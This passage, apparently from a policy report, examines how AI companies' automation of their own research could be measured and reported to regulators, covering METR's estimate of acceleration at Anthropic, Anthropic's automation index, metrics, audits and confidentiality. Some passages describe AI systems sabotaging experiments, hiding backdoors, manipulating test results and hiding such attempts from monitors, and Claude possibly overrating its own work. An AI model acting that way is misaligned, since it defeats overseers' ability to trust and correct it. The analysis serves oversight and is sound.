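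METR's assessment in November is the strongest evidence that AI has since begun to accelerate progress. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already following the faster trend. On Anthropic's index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was a roughly twofold increase, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

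METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

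These figures are uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Infobae reports that METR accepted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate real progress, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. METR also thought it could be underestimating the acceleration if companies soon automate more kinds of research. METR writes in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the redactions covered most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

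The scale of the index is also a problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100, and the spacing depends on choices the scale's designers made. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points a year, not necessarily twice the gain in useful ability. This weakens any claim about the exact size of the acceleration, and it equally weakens the steady trend that sceptics cite.

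### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. By then, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

Within about three months, Anthropic went from denying to accepting that it had reached this threshold. In its August Risk Report, the company judged that its models were still below the threshold. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Zvi says estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, also did not find a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

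METR partly disagreed with the August judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's next two documents appeared to conflict. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. A day later, it filed an amended prospectus for its share sale stating that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true because the system card concerns one model, while the prospectus rests on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

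The prospectus is a forecast by the company with the most information, and it supersedes the September finding, but it does not prove that AI had doubled the pace by then. METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold speedup, but METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI accounts for a speedup of about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

### Did automation rise first?

These dates allow a rough test of whether automation rises before capabilities jump. Progress on Anthropic's index sped up in about October 2025. Five months later, Claude led only about 1% of the company's research work, and that share did not reach 26% until August 2026. An official watching the share would have seen it start to rise well after progress sped up.

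This isn't quite a fair test, because METR attributes much of the early acceleration to other causes. For the part that AI caused, the evidence suggests that automation and speed rose together during 2026. If an official had read the August figure, assumed that Claude's share would keep rising by five points a month, and applied the simple formula, they would have expected a twofold speedup around February 2027. METR found roughly that pace in October 2026.

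A broader measure may have given an earlier signal. Anthropic reports that Claude's share of its merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. If most of that rise came in 2025, it preceded the acceleration, but nobody outside the company can tell from the two end points alone.

Another candidate is models' scores on tests of research skills. Chan and colleagues class such tests as leading indicators of whether AI *could* automate research, and treat measures of actual use separately. A company may have a model that can do much of the work before its staff trust it or have the chips to run it. Test scores should therefore rise before the automation figures, at least when a company tests each model before relying on it. They would also give more false alarms, since a model that can do the work in a test may never do much of it in practice.

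### Whether the acceleration could feed itself

The most worrying form of acceleration is one that would continue even if the company stopped adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and work out the condition for it. They multiply three numbers:

- how fast algorithms improve compared with the growth in research effort;
- how much research effort increases when models become more capable;
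- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

If the product is greater than one, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. If it is less than one, each round adds less than the one before and the effect fades, unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first number at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, using Epoch's index. The second is largely unknown, but it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would need to make research about 15% more productive. That is demanding, since one point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

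They then estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's staff came to report a fourfold productivity gain, or about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger. They thought the fourfold figure was probably too high, which would make the loop weaker than estimated.

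The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If researchers had become only 1.6 times as productive, the gain would be about 3% per point, far below the required 15%. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that input would lower the requirement to about 7%, which is below their 9% gain. Research effort has probably also grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

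Newer surveys suggest a stronger loop, though they may be unreliable. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A true doubling would meet the 15% requirement if the two models were less than about five points apart. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

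Ramez Naam, a futurist and author, is more sceptical. In September, he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each gain should yield less than the last, further progress would take exponentially more money and chips, and there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report weakens the last reason, at least for Anthropic, but the others still hold. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who built their own economic model, also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

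*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September paper by more than 20 researchers, takes the possibility more seriously without predicting it. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to InfoCom, they argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. They accept that hardware limits, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could prevent an explosion. They want companies to report AI's share of research, the pace of progress, how research spending is distributed and their own use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. Srugim, an Israeli news site, quotes their warning that the window for action may close once an explosion starts.

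An early warning can be useful even if the loop isn't self-sustaining. A company that keeps buying chips could double its pace with a weak loop, which would halve the time governments have to prepare for each new model. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during its work.

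### From faster research to dangerous abilities

The weakest part of the early-warning argument is the claim that dangerous abilities appear only after research speeds up. Mythos Preview brought a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and Anthropic attributed the model's gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research. An official watching the share of work that Claude led would have seen about 1% in March. If Todd is right about the unusually large training run, a company can produce a dangerous model by spending more on computing power, even if its automation figures don't change.

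Faster research might also improve some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones that matter in the wider economy. They expect faster progress first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much later in messier work. Hacking resembles the first group, since a program can test whether an attack worked. Developing a biological weapon takes laboratory work that is slower to check. Automation figures might therefore give little warning of better hacking models, and more warning of comparable gains in biology.

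Better algorithms may also need more chips before they produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 4 and T is 2, capability is 2 × 2 = 4. Doubling A to 8 changes nothing, but doubling T to 4 raises capability to 16. In that case, agents could find excellent algorithms months before the company had enough computing power to use them. Officials would get more warning, and could learn more about when capabilities would jump from the company's chip orders than from its automation figures.

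### How much warning a filing would give

How soon a government hears about a change depends on when in the quarter it happens. ARI would leave filing deadlines to the regulator. If companies had 30 days to file after a quarter ends, a jump in automation on January 1 would reach officials on April 30, about 120 days later. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months. At that rate, models would by then handle tasks about twice as long, or nearly four times as long if progress doubled in speed.

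The table compares this with a material-change report, assuming that the company takes two weeks to notice the jump and that four business days amount to six calendar days.

| Report | Delay | Growth in task length, doubling every four months | Growth in task length, doubling every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, change on the first day | 120 days | 2.0 times | 3.9 times |
| Quarterly, change mid-quarter | 75 days | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
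| Material change | 20 days | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

A material-change report would therefore save about 100 days in the worst case and 55 days if the change occurred in the middle of a quarter. Cutting the filing period for quarterly reports from 30 days to 10 would save only 20 days.

Officials' warning time is the gap between the rise in automation and the dangerous new model, minus these delays. If the gap were six months, a quarterly report could leave as little as two months of warning, and a material-change report more than five. If the gap were three months, the slowest quarterly report would arrive after the model. Nobody has measured the gap, and the Mythos Preview case suggests that it can be zero or that there may be no rise to report.

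The four-day deadline also begins only when the company discovers a change. METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold by July 15, but Anthropic did not announce that they had until November 10. That delay of 118 days was almost long enough for task length to double. A four-day rule tied to the threshold would not have shortened it, because in August Anthropic did not believe its models had crossed. A rule tied to a measured share of the work would probably have worked better, since a rise from 1% to 26% in five months would look material on almost any definition.

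### Results that would settle the question

Automation would be a proven leading indicator if, at several companies, AI's share of research rose months before internal models began to improve faster. Companies that automated more should also speed up more afterwards, and their models should gain dangerous abilities sooner than the earlier trend predicts. Researchers would have to date each model by when the company finished training it, because release dates come later and would make automation appear to lead by more than it does.

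If AI did 70% of a company's research at ten times human speed, the formula predicts a speedup of about 2.7. If the company's internal models stayed on the old trend for a year after that, scarce computing power or diminishing returns would be cancelling the gain, and officials should stop treating the automated share of research as a warning. They should also give it less weight if progress regularly sped up before automation rose, or if the most dangerous models kept coming from companies whose automation had barely changed.

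So far METR has examined one acceleration at one company, and the figures suggest that automation and progress increased at about the same time. Reports of automation could still help a government that otherwise sees only released models, because the three models METR saw were already better than any on sale. But internal test scores would give the same early view, and they would also reveal a jump that came from a larger training run.

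## Can the automation of AI research be measured?

Companies can count many things that change as AI takes over AI research, from chip-hours to code reviews, but no single count measures the whole change. Someone who reads that AI leads 26% of a company's research needs to know what the percentage is a share of, who classified the work, and whether another company would have classified it the same way.

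### Fourteen possible measures

The longest list of candidate metrics is from Chan and colleagues, who proposed 14 in March 2026 because benchmarks show little about how much a company relies on AI. They recommend reading the metrics together. For example, they would worry if AI gained more influence over big decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work.

The table groups the metrics by the main question each helps to answer, although several help to answer more than one. The ratings are Chan and colleagues' own. Feasibility is how easily a company could collect the data, and sensitivity is how much harm the company might suffer if others saw the data.

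| Question | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Tests of research skills | High | Low |
| | Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| How much of it does AI do? | Staff surveys of AI use and uplift | High | Low |
| | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| | Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
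| | Headcount and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| | Distribution of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| | Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| | AI permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How fast is AI improving? | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
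| Do people still have control? | Tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

To track real automation and oversight, Chan and colleagues mainly recommend seven of these metrics: the distribution of computing power, capital share, headcount, permission lists, high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and subversion attempts. They warn that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened.

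### Chips, money, staff and permissions

An AI company divides its chips among training, experiments, evaluation, serving customers and running its own AI agents. If it uses more of its computing power for its own agents, especially compared with what it uses for customers, AI is probably doing more of the research. The comparison also helps to separate automation from ordinary growth. Companies already track chip use closely because they plan and reserve hardware for training runs months ahead. Sorting jobs by purpose is harder, but Chan and colleagues think software could label each one as staff submit it. The measure can still mislead, because a more efficient model needs fewer chips for the same work, and a surge in customer demand changes the proportions without any change in the research.

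ARI's compute share also counts chip-hours but measures something different. Suppose an agent uses 1,000 chip-hours to plan and write experiments that then take 50,000 chip-hours to run. Chan and colleagues would put 1,000 hours under running agents and 50,000 under experiments. ARI would count all 51,000 as autonomous work, provided nobody directed the agent. ARI's figure is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but an examiner would have to establish whether a person had directed each job. The cluster's records may show which account submitted a job but not whose idea it was.

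Capital share is the part of research spending that goes on computing power instead of salaries and other costs:

capital share = research computing costs / total research spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research computing and $1 billion on everything else, so its capital share is 67%. If it replaced staff costing $400 million with agents that used $400 million of computing, the share would rise to 80%. However, one extra training run costing $2 billion would also raise it to 80%, with no change in who did the research. If computing prices fell by a quarter, the share would drop to 60%. Companies can easily calculate this figure from their accounts, and tax law already has a standard definition of research spending, but a change in the figure has many possible causes.

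Headcount has a similar weakness. Fewer researchers could mean that AI is doing more of the work, and would leave fewer people to supervise it. Chan and colleagues would count researchers by team and seniority and compare how much individuals achieve, since people who use AI well might achieve far more than their colleagues. Companies already have the counts, but salaries, code changes and computing budgets are poor measures of the value of someone's research. Headcount can also fall because a company is short of money. And as AI automates some steps, people who can do the remaining ones become more valuable, so a company might keep hiring until automation was nearly complete, which makes headcount a poor early warning.

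A permission list sets out what AI systems may do and how much human approval they need, for actions such as changing production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data. Companies that use agents have to make these choices anyway, so they would only need to write them down in one place. An agent that can start large training runs without approval probably does more of the research, and its mistakes could do more harm. However, the list may not reflect how much oversight happens in practice, because a company might require approval for every training run while a manager approves them all within seconds.

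### Decisions, working time and sabotage

Counting code or chips does little to show whether AI influences the direction of research, so Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff whenever they make a major decision, such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power among teams or deploying a model. Staff would tick what AI had contributed, for example whether it proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. They would also rate how crucial its contribution was and describe how people had checked it.

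A company could attach the survey to the sign-off it already requires for a training run. But the answers would be opinions, and researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Chan and colleagues list this metric among the most feasible ways to start tracking oversight, but elsewhere they rate its feasibility as low to moderate, partly because a company must first define which decisions count.

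Measuring how researchers spend their time would rely less on opinion. Software could sort what people do on their screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, directing an AI assistant and reviewing its output. Chan and colleagues would treat a shift from writing code to directing and reviewing AI as strong evidence of automation. The software could not record time spent thinking away from a computer, and employees might object to the surveillance. A fall in reviewing time, say from ten hours a week to four, would also be hard to interpret, because researchers might have better tools or might have stopped reading carefully.

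Subversion incidents are attempts by an AI system to undermine research, such as sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in production code or manipulating test results. A company would record each attempt, including failed ones, along with its severity, how staff detected it and whether it looked deliberate. Deciding what to include is difficult because an agent that deletes a colleague's test may be sabotaging the work or may have misread an instruction. The count could also be far too low, because a system trying to subvert research would try to avoid detection.

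Anthropic's monitoring figures show how hard such counts are to interpret. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents, and that its monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That comes to more than 20,000 blocked actions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many were attempts at sabotage. If it doubled the next month, the agents might have behaved worse, Anthropic might have used twice as many of them, or it might have made the monitor stricter.

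### How Anthropic's index works

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published as a prototype in September 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to measure AI's share of research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, which Anthropic calls "collaborates", AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

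Suppose a researcher wants training data to load faster. At AL3, she might ask Claude to rewrite one part of the code at a time, check each change and decide what to try next. At AL4, she would ask for data to load 20% faster with identical results, and later review a nearly finished solution. At AL5, Claude would notice the slow loading, work out a fix, test it and deploy it without her.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude studied how the tasks were done and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

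By this method, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. News reports have presented these figures imprecisely. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude's share rose from "effectively nothing at the start of the year" and that Claude collaborates on about 90% of staff's work. The 90% includes the 26% that Claude leads, so roughly 64% of the work was at the collaborating level. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly, but it does not appear to have published an update by early December.

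The headline figure of 26% depends heavily on where the line between AL3 and AL4 is drawn. "Close human direction" is hard to distinguish from supervision through "a high-level prompt", and most of Anthropic's work falls just below the line. If a different reading of these terms moved a tenth of the collaborative work above the line, the figure would rise to about 32%.

The share also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks. If each of those would take a person one hour and each of the other 74 would take ten, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. Amdahl's law, which relates automation to the pace of research, uses the share of hours. An outside reader therefore needs to know the weights to predict a speedup from the index.

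A list of tasks from July mainly reflects what people and agents did in July. If Anthropic used the same list for February, it would miss work that agents had since made unnecessary and include work that barely existed then. Statisticians who measure consumer prices have the same problem because people's shopping changes, so they regularly update their list of goods. Anthropic could also update its list, as long as it published results from both the old and new lists for one period so that readers could see how much the update had changed the result.

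### Claude as the judge of Claude

A model can rate thousands of tasks far faster than people could, and two people might apply the scale differently. But the risk that Anthropic acknowledges could take several forms. Claude might rate its own contributions too generously, and some of the records it reads may be summaries it wrote about its own work. If Anthropic replaced the rating model with a newer one, the index could also move even though the research had not changed.

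The low figure for February is some evidence that the judge did not consistently overrate Claude. If half of Anthropic's research that month had been at the collaborating level, and the judge had wrongly promoted one in ten of those tasks to "leads", the index would have been at least 5% instead of under 1%. This holds only if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, and it would not reveal a bias that grew as agents wrote more of the records.

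Anthropic could test for that by asking people to rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's answers, then publishing how often their ratings matched Claude's. A model from another company could rate the same sample. Neither check would require Anthropic to publish the tasks, and the independent evaluators it plans to bring in could run both.

### Other figures companies publish

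The most familiar measure is the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite an earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 in which Alphabet, Google's parent company, put AI's share of new code at Google at 50%. Anthropic's higher figure, more than 80% of merged code, does not show that it had automated more of its AI research than Google. Google also writes code for search, maps and phones, and the two figures come from different times. AI-generated code may also include both a suggested line that a developer accepted and the work of an agent left alone for a day.

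As AI writes more code, the bottleneck can also move to another stage of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude generated more code. If the company reviewed less to remove that bottleneck, the risk would grow, but the measured share of AI-written code might not change.

OpenAI chose a milestone instead of a share. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. This milestone doesn't measure how often staff use the system. OpenAI's rate of human intervention adds some of that detail. In November, agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks. If more than half of those successful tasks still needed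 human help, agents completed fewer than 23% of all the tasks without it. This is only a rough estimate, because the September and November figures may cover different kinds of task.

Anthropic also publishes success rates. According to gentic.news, Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026. This is higher than OpenAI's 46%, but each company chose its own tasks and decided what counted as success. A company could raise its rate by giving agents easier work.

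| Published figure | What it counts | Why it can't be compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 50% (last quarter of 2025) | New code that AI generated | Covers all of Google's software, not only AI research |
| Anthropic, over 80% (May 2026) | Merged code that Claude wrote | Leaves out ideas, experiments and analysis |
| Anthropic, 26% (August 2026) | Research work that Claude led | Depends on one company's task list and on Claude's ratings |
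| Anthropic, about 30,000 (August 2026) | Agents working at the same time on its most-used internal platform | A total, with no measure of what each agent achieved |
| OpenAI, 46% (November 2026) | Multi-hour research tasks that agents completed | A share of the tasks given to agents, not of all research |
| OpenAI, 5.7 (November 2026) | Agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day | Measures activity, useful or not |
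| Anthropic staff, about 4 times (March 2026) | Uplift that staff estimated for themselves | Rests on memory and opinion |

Even figures from one company can conflict if a reader confuses them. Anthropic reported that safety work used 6% of all its computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power for the part of that research driven by AI. Ghaffary's article combines these figures, saying that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources go to safety monitoring. That is a different claim because Anthropic also uses computing power to serve customers and does safety research that isn't monitoring.

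### People's estimates of their own speed

Surveys are the easiest way to measure uplift, but there is strong evidence against trusting them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues describe in *Measuring the impact of early-2025 AI on experienced open-source developer productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

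AI tools have improved a lot since then, and METR no longer uses this result as an estimate of their effect. It began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design*. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now needed about 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones needed about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

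That problem will get worse, because a trial needs people willing to work without AI, and there may be few of them at a company where Claude writes most of the code. The method that exposed the error in developers' estimates is therefore becoming harder to use just as companies rely more on those estimates. METR could still compare AI with people on matched test tasks, as Chan and colleagues suggest, though test tasks are tidier than real research.

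The 2025 trial shows that confident, skilled people can misjudge their own speed by about 40 percentage points, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers are wrong in the same direction. METR relied on its earlier research of this kind when it criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Chan and colleagues add that people may overrate a tool because it is new, then underrate it once they are used to it. People may also stop counting a task that AI has taken over completely, because it no longer feels like part of their job.

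The figure a company reports also depends on how it summarises the answers. According to gentic.news, the fourfold figure from March 2026 was the median answer of 130 research staff, so half of them estimated more and half less. The Indian Express calls the twelvefold figure from October an average, while Infobae reports gains of up to 12 times. A median, an average and a maximum can differ widely. If nine people estimate a fourfold gain and a tenth person estimates 84-fold, the median is 4, the average is 12 and the maximum is 84.

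Survey questions about output can also be interpreted in several ways. A researcher who runs 12 experiments instead of one might truthfully report 12 times as much output, even if 11 of the experiments were not worth running. METR judged that its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but found them hard to interpret.

### More activity, fewer results

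Counting activity instead of asking people avoids relying on their memory but can exaggerate AI's effect even more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). With gains of that size, a project that used to make 100 code changes for every ten releases would make 280 changes for 13 releases, or about 22 changes per release instead of ten.

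Some of the extra changes, such as tests or repairs, may be valuable without leading to a release. AI companies also aim to produce better models rather than downloads, so the finding may not carry over exactly. But it is a reason not to treat merged code or agent-workdays as a measure of research.

Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from the reported rise in the company's code output. In his model, the answer depends on how well extra code can replace other work. In the strictest case, a project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If a researcher used to spend half her time on each and coding became instant, she could spend all her time on the other work, complete twice as many projects and need twice as much code. Any further rise in code would have to come from faster progress on the other work,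 or from code that the projects didn't need.

In a looser case, researchers could use easily produced code to replace some of the thinking, such as by testing ten versions of an idea instead of reasoning about which is best. A large rise in code would then bring a larger gain in research, though still smaller than the rise in code. But a commenter on Kwa's post described product teams that tested more ideas and found good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, so the same code figures can support quite different estimates of uplift.

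### What an auditor could check

METR's work at Anthropic gives a good idea of which records a company has. According to Zvi, METR could see headcount, computing used for training, spending on agents over time, lines of code, internal surveys by team and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. An auditor could check a company's filing against many of these records, but every measure would require some judgment.

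| Measure | What an auditor could check | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of computing power | Job records from the cluster | Which jobs are research, and whether a person directed them |
| Capital share | Accounts and payroll | Which spending is research |
| Permission lists | Settings on the company's systems | Whether the people approving requests really consider them |
| Share of code AI wrote | Labels in the code records | How to count code that people and AI wrote together |
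| Researchers' time | Logs from tracking software | Whether time spent reviewing was careful |
| Subversion incidents | Monitoring logs and alerts | Whether the AI system meant to cause harm |
| R&D Automation Index | The task list, and a sample re-rated by others | The level assigned to each task |
| Staff surveys and high-stakes decisions | The original questions and answers | Whether the answers are right |

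The measures near the top are the safest basis for a legal duty. An auditor could compare the reported chip-hours with the cluster's own records and catch a company that left out a third of its jobs. With the survey, an auditor could confirm only that the company had reported the answers accurately, not that the answers were right, since nobody knows how long the work would have taken without AI. Research on labelling could make measures of AI-generated code easier to audit. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has proposed a standard for marking which parts of a program AI generated.

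Outside reviewers can check a company's evidence and still disagree with the company about what it shows. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic and METR were looking at much of the same evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, a staff survey and the company's own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

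A regulator could also ask for measures of the models themselves, such as perplexity, which OpenAI proposed, and try to infer the effect of automation from them. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a logarithm of perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models, where lower is better. But Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 did almost three years earlier, because OpenAI's gains over that time came mostly from later stages of training. A regulator that watched only perplexity would have missed those gains. The scores also depend on the test text and on how a company's software divides it into pieces. Examiners could reduce that problem by running every model on the same private text and scoring the result per character, but the score would still measure only one part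 of a model's ability.

### Meeting a target without real change

Once a figure matters, companies have a reason to manage it. A law might impose extra duties above a certain compute share, require a minimum amount of human review, or treat any jump of ten points as a material change. Investors might reward a company for a high share. In each case, a company could get the number it wanted without changing its research.

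Suppose ARI's rules became law and the regulator imposed tougher controls once agents ran 50% of a company's research computing on their own. A company at 60% could ask staff to click "approve" on a list of jobs that agents had planned. If an examiner accepted this as human direction, the share might fall to 40% even though staff had given the experiments no more thought. ARI's test of whether supervisors have the time and information to assess the work is meant to catch this, but it makes the figure that is easiest to check depend on judgment.

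AI's share of code is even easier for a company to manipulate. If people and agents each write 1,000 lines, AI's share is 50%. If the company then asks agents to add 3,000 lines of routine tests, the share rises to 80%, even though people wrote the same amount as before. A company that wanted a lower share could let agents draft the code and have staff retype parts of it.

An index of tasks depends on how the company divides up the work. Suppose Claude leads two of ten tasks, or 20%. If the company split each of those two into five smaller tasks and left the others alone, Claude would lead ten of 18, or 56%. This could happen by accident, because a team that hands work to agents often has to break it into smaller pieces first. Headcount can also mislead if a company moves researchers to a contractor, and permission lists can mislead if it requires human approval for every training run but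 lets one person approve them all.

A regulator can make these tricks harder by fixing definitions in advance, drawing its own random sample of tasks, and requiring companies to recalculate old figures whenever they change a method. It can also compare measures that a company would struggle to manipulate at the same time. For example, a company that kept its compute share under a limit by having staff approve jobs in bulk would still have to explain why its spending on agents had tripled while its researchers' review hours had not changed. Chan and colleagues also recommend using their metrics in combination, because each can compensate for another's faults.

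## Can the reports be confidential and still be checked?

Companies want to keep some of these figures from their competitors, and a government can't rely on figures that nobody outside the company has checked. ARI tries to meet both needs by keeping the filings from the public while giving examiners access to the records behind them. Critics can object that filings may leak and that examiners may see too little to catch a false figure.

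### What a rival or a foreign state could learn

Chan and colleagues rate compute shares as highly sensitive because they can reveal a company's total resources and how productive its research is. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing the computing power used for pre-training, the first main stage of training, in 2024. Compute shares can also reveal a company's plans. If a company used 20% of its chips for pre-training in one quarter and 60% in the next, a rival could guess that a large new model was coming and launch its own sooner. ARI's figure, agents' share of the computing used for evaluation, would reveal less because it does not show how many chips the company has or what it is training. But an examiner would need the totals to check that share, so the records behind a filing are more sensitive than the filing itself.

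Headcount is much less sensitive. Chan and colleagues note that outsiders can already estimate the number of researchers from sites such as LinkedIn. A report on automation needs only the number of people in each kind of work. It can leave out salaries and team goals, which would reveal more, and names, which a foreign intelligence service could use to choose whom to approach.

A list of the tasks a company gives to AI could directly help its competitors. If a company reported that agents now choose most of its training data, rivals would learn that this works without running the experiments themselves. Charnock and colleagues think general descriptions would avoid most of this harm and add little to what companies already publish. OpenAI, for example, has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Fist and colleagues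 also think the risk is manageable, but the redactions in METR's report suggest that Anthropic is more worried.

The capabilities of unreleased models matter most for national security. A foreign state that learned of a model far better at hacking than any publicly available would know which company to break into, and how urgently. The commercial harm from a leak is usually shorter-lived, because competitors can test the model themselves once the company releases it.

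Charnock and colleagues would give compute figures only to regulators, or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements, because publishing the figures could also spur rivals to race. The risk is plausible, but the companies were competing to automate research before anyone published these figures. A year before OpenAI's first report on research acceleration, its chief executive, Altman, announced a goal of having an automated researcher by March 2028. Secrecy can also encourage a race, since a company that can't see its rival's progress may overestimate it.

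### Keeping the filings secret

Filing only with the government removes most of these risks as long as the government keeps the filings secret. The Freedom of Information Act lets Americans request records from federal agencies, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers at least information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. ARI relies on this exemption, and its filings would probably qualify.

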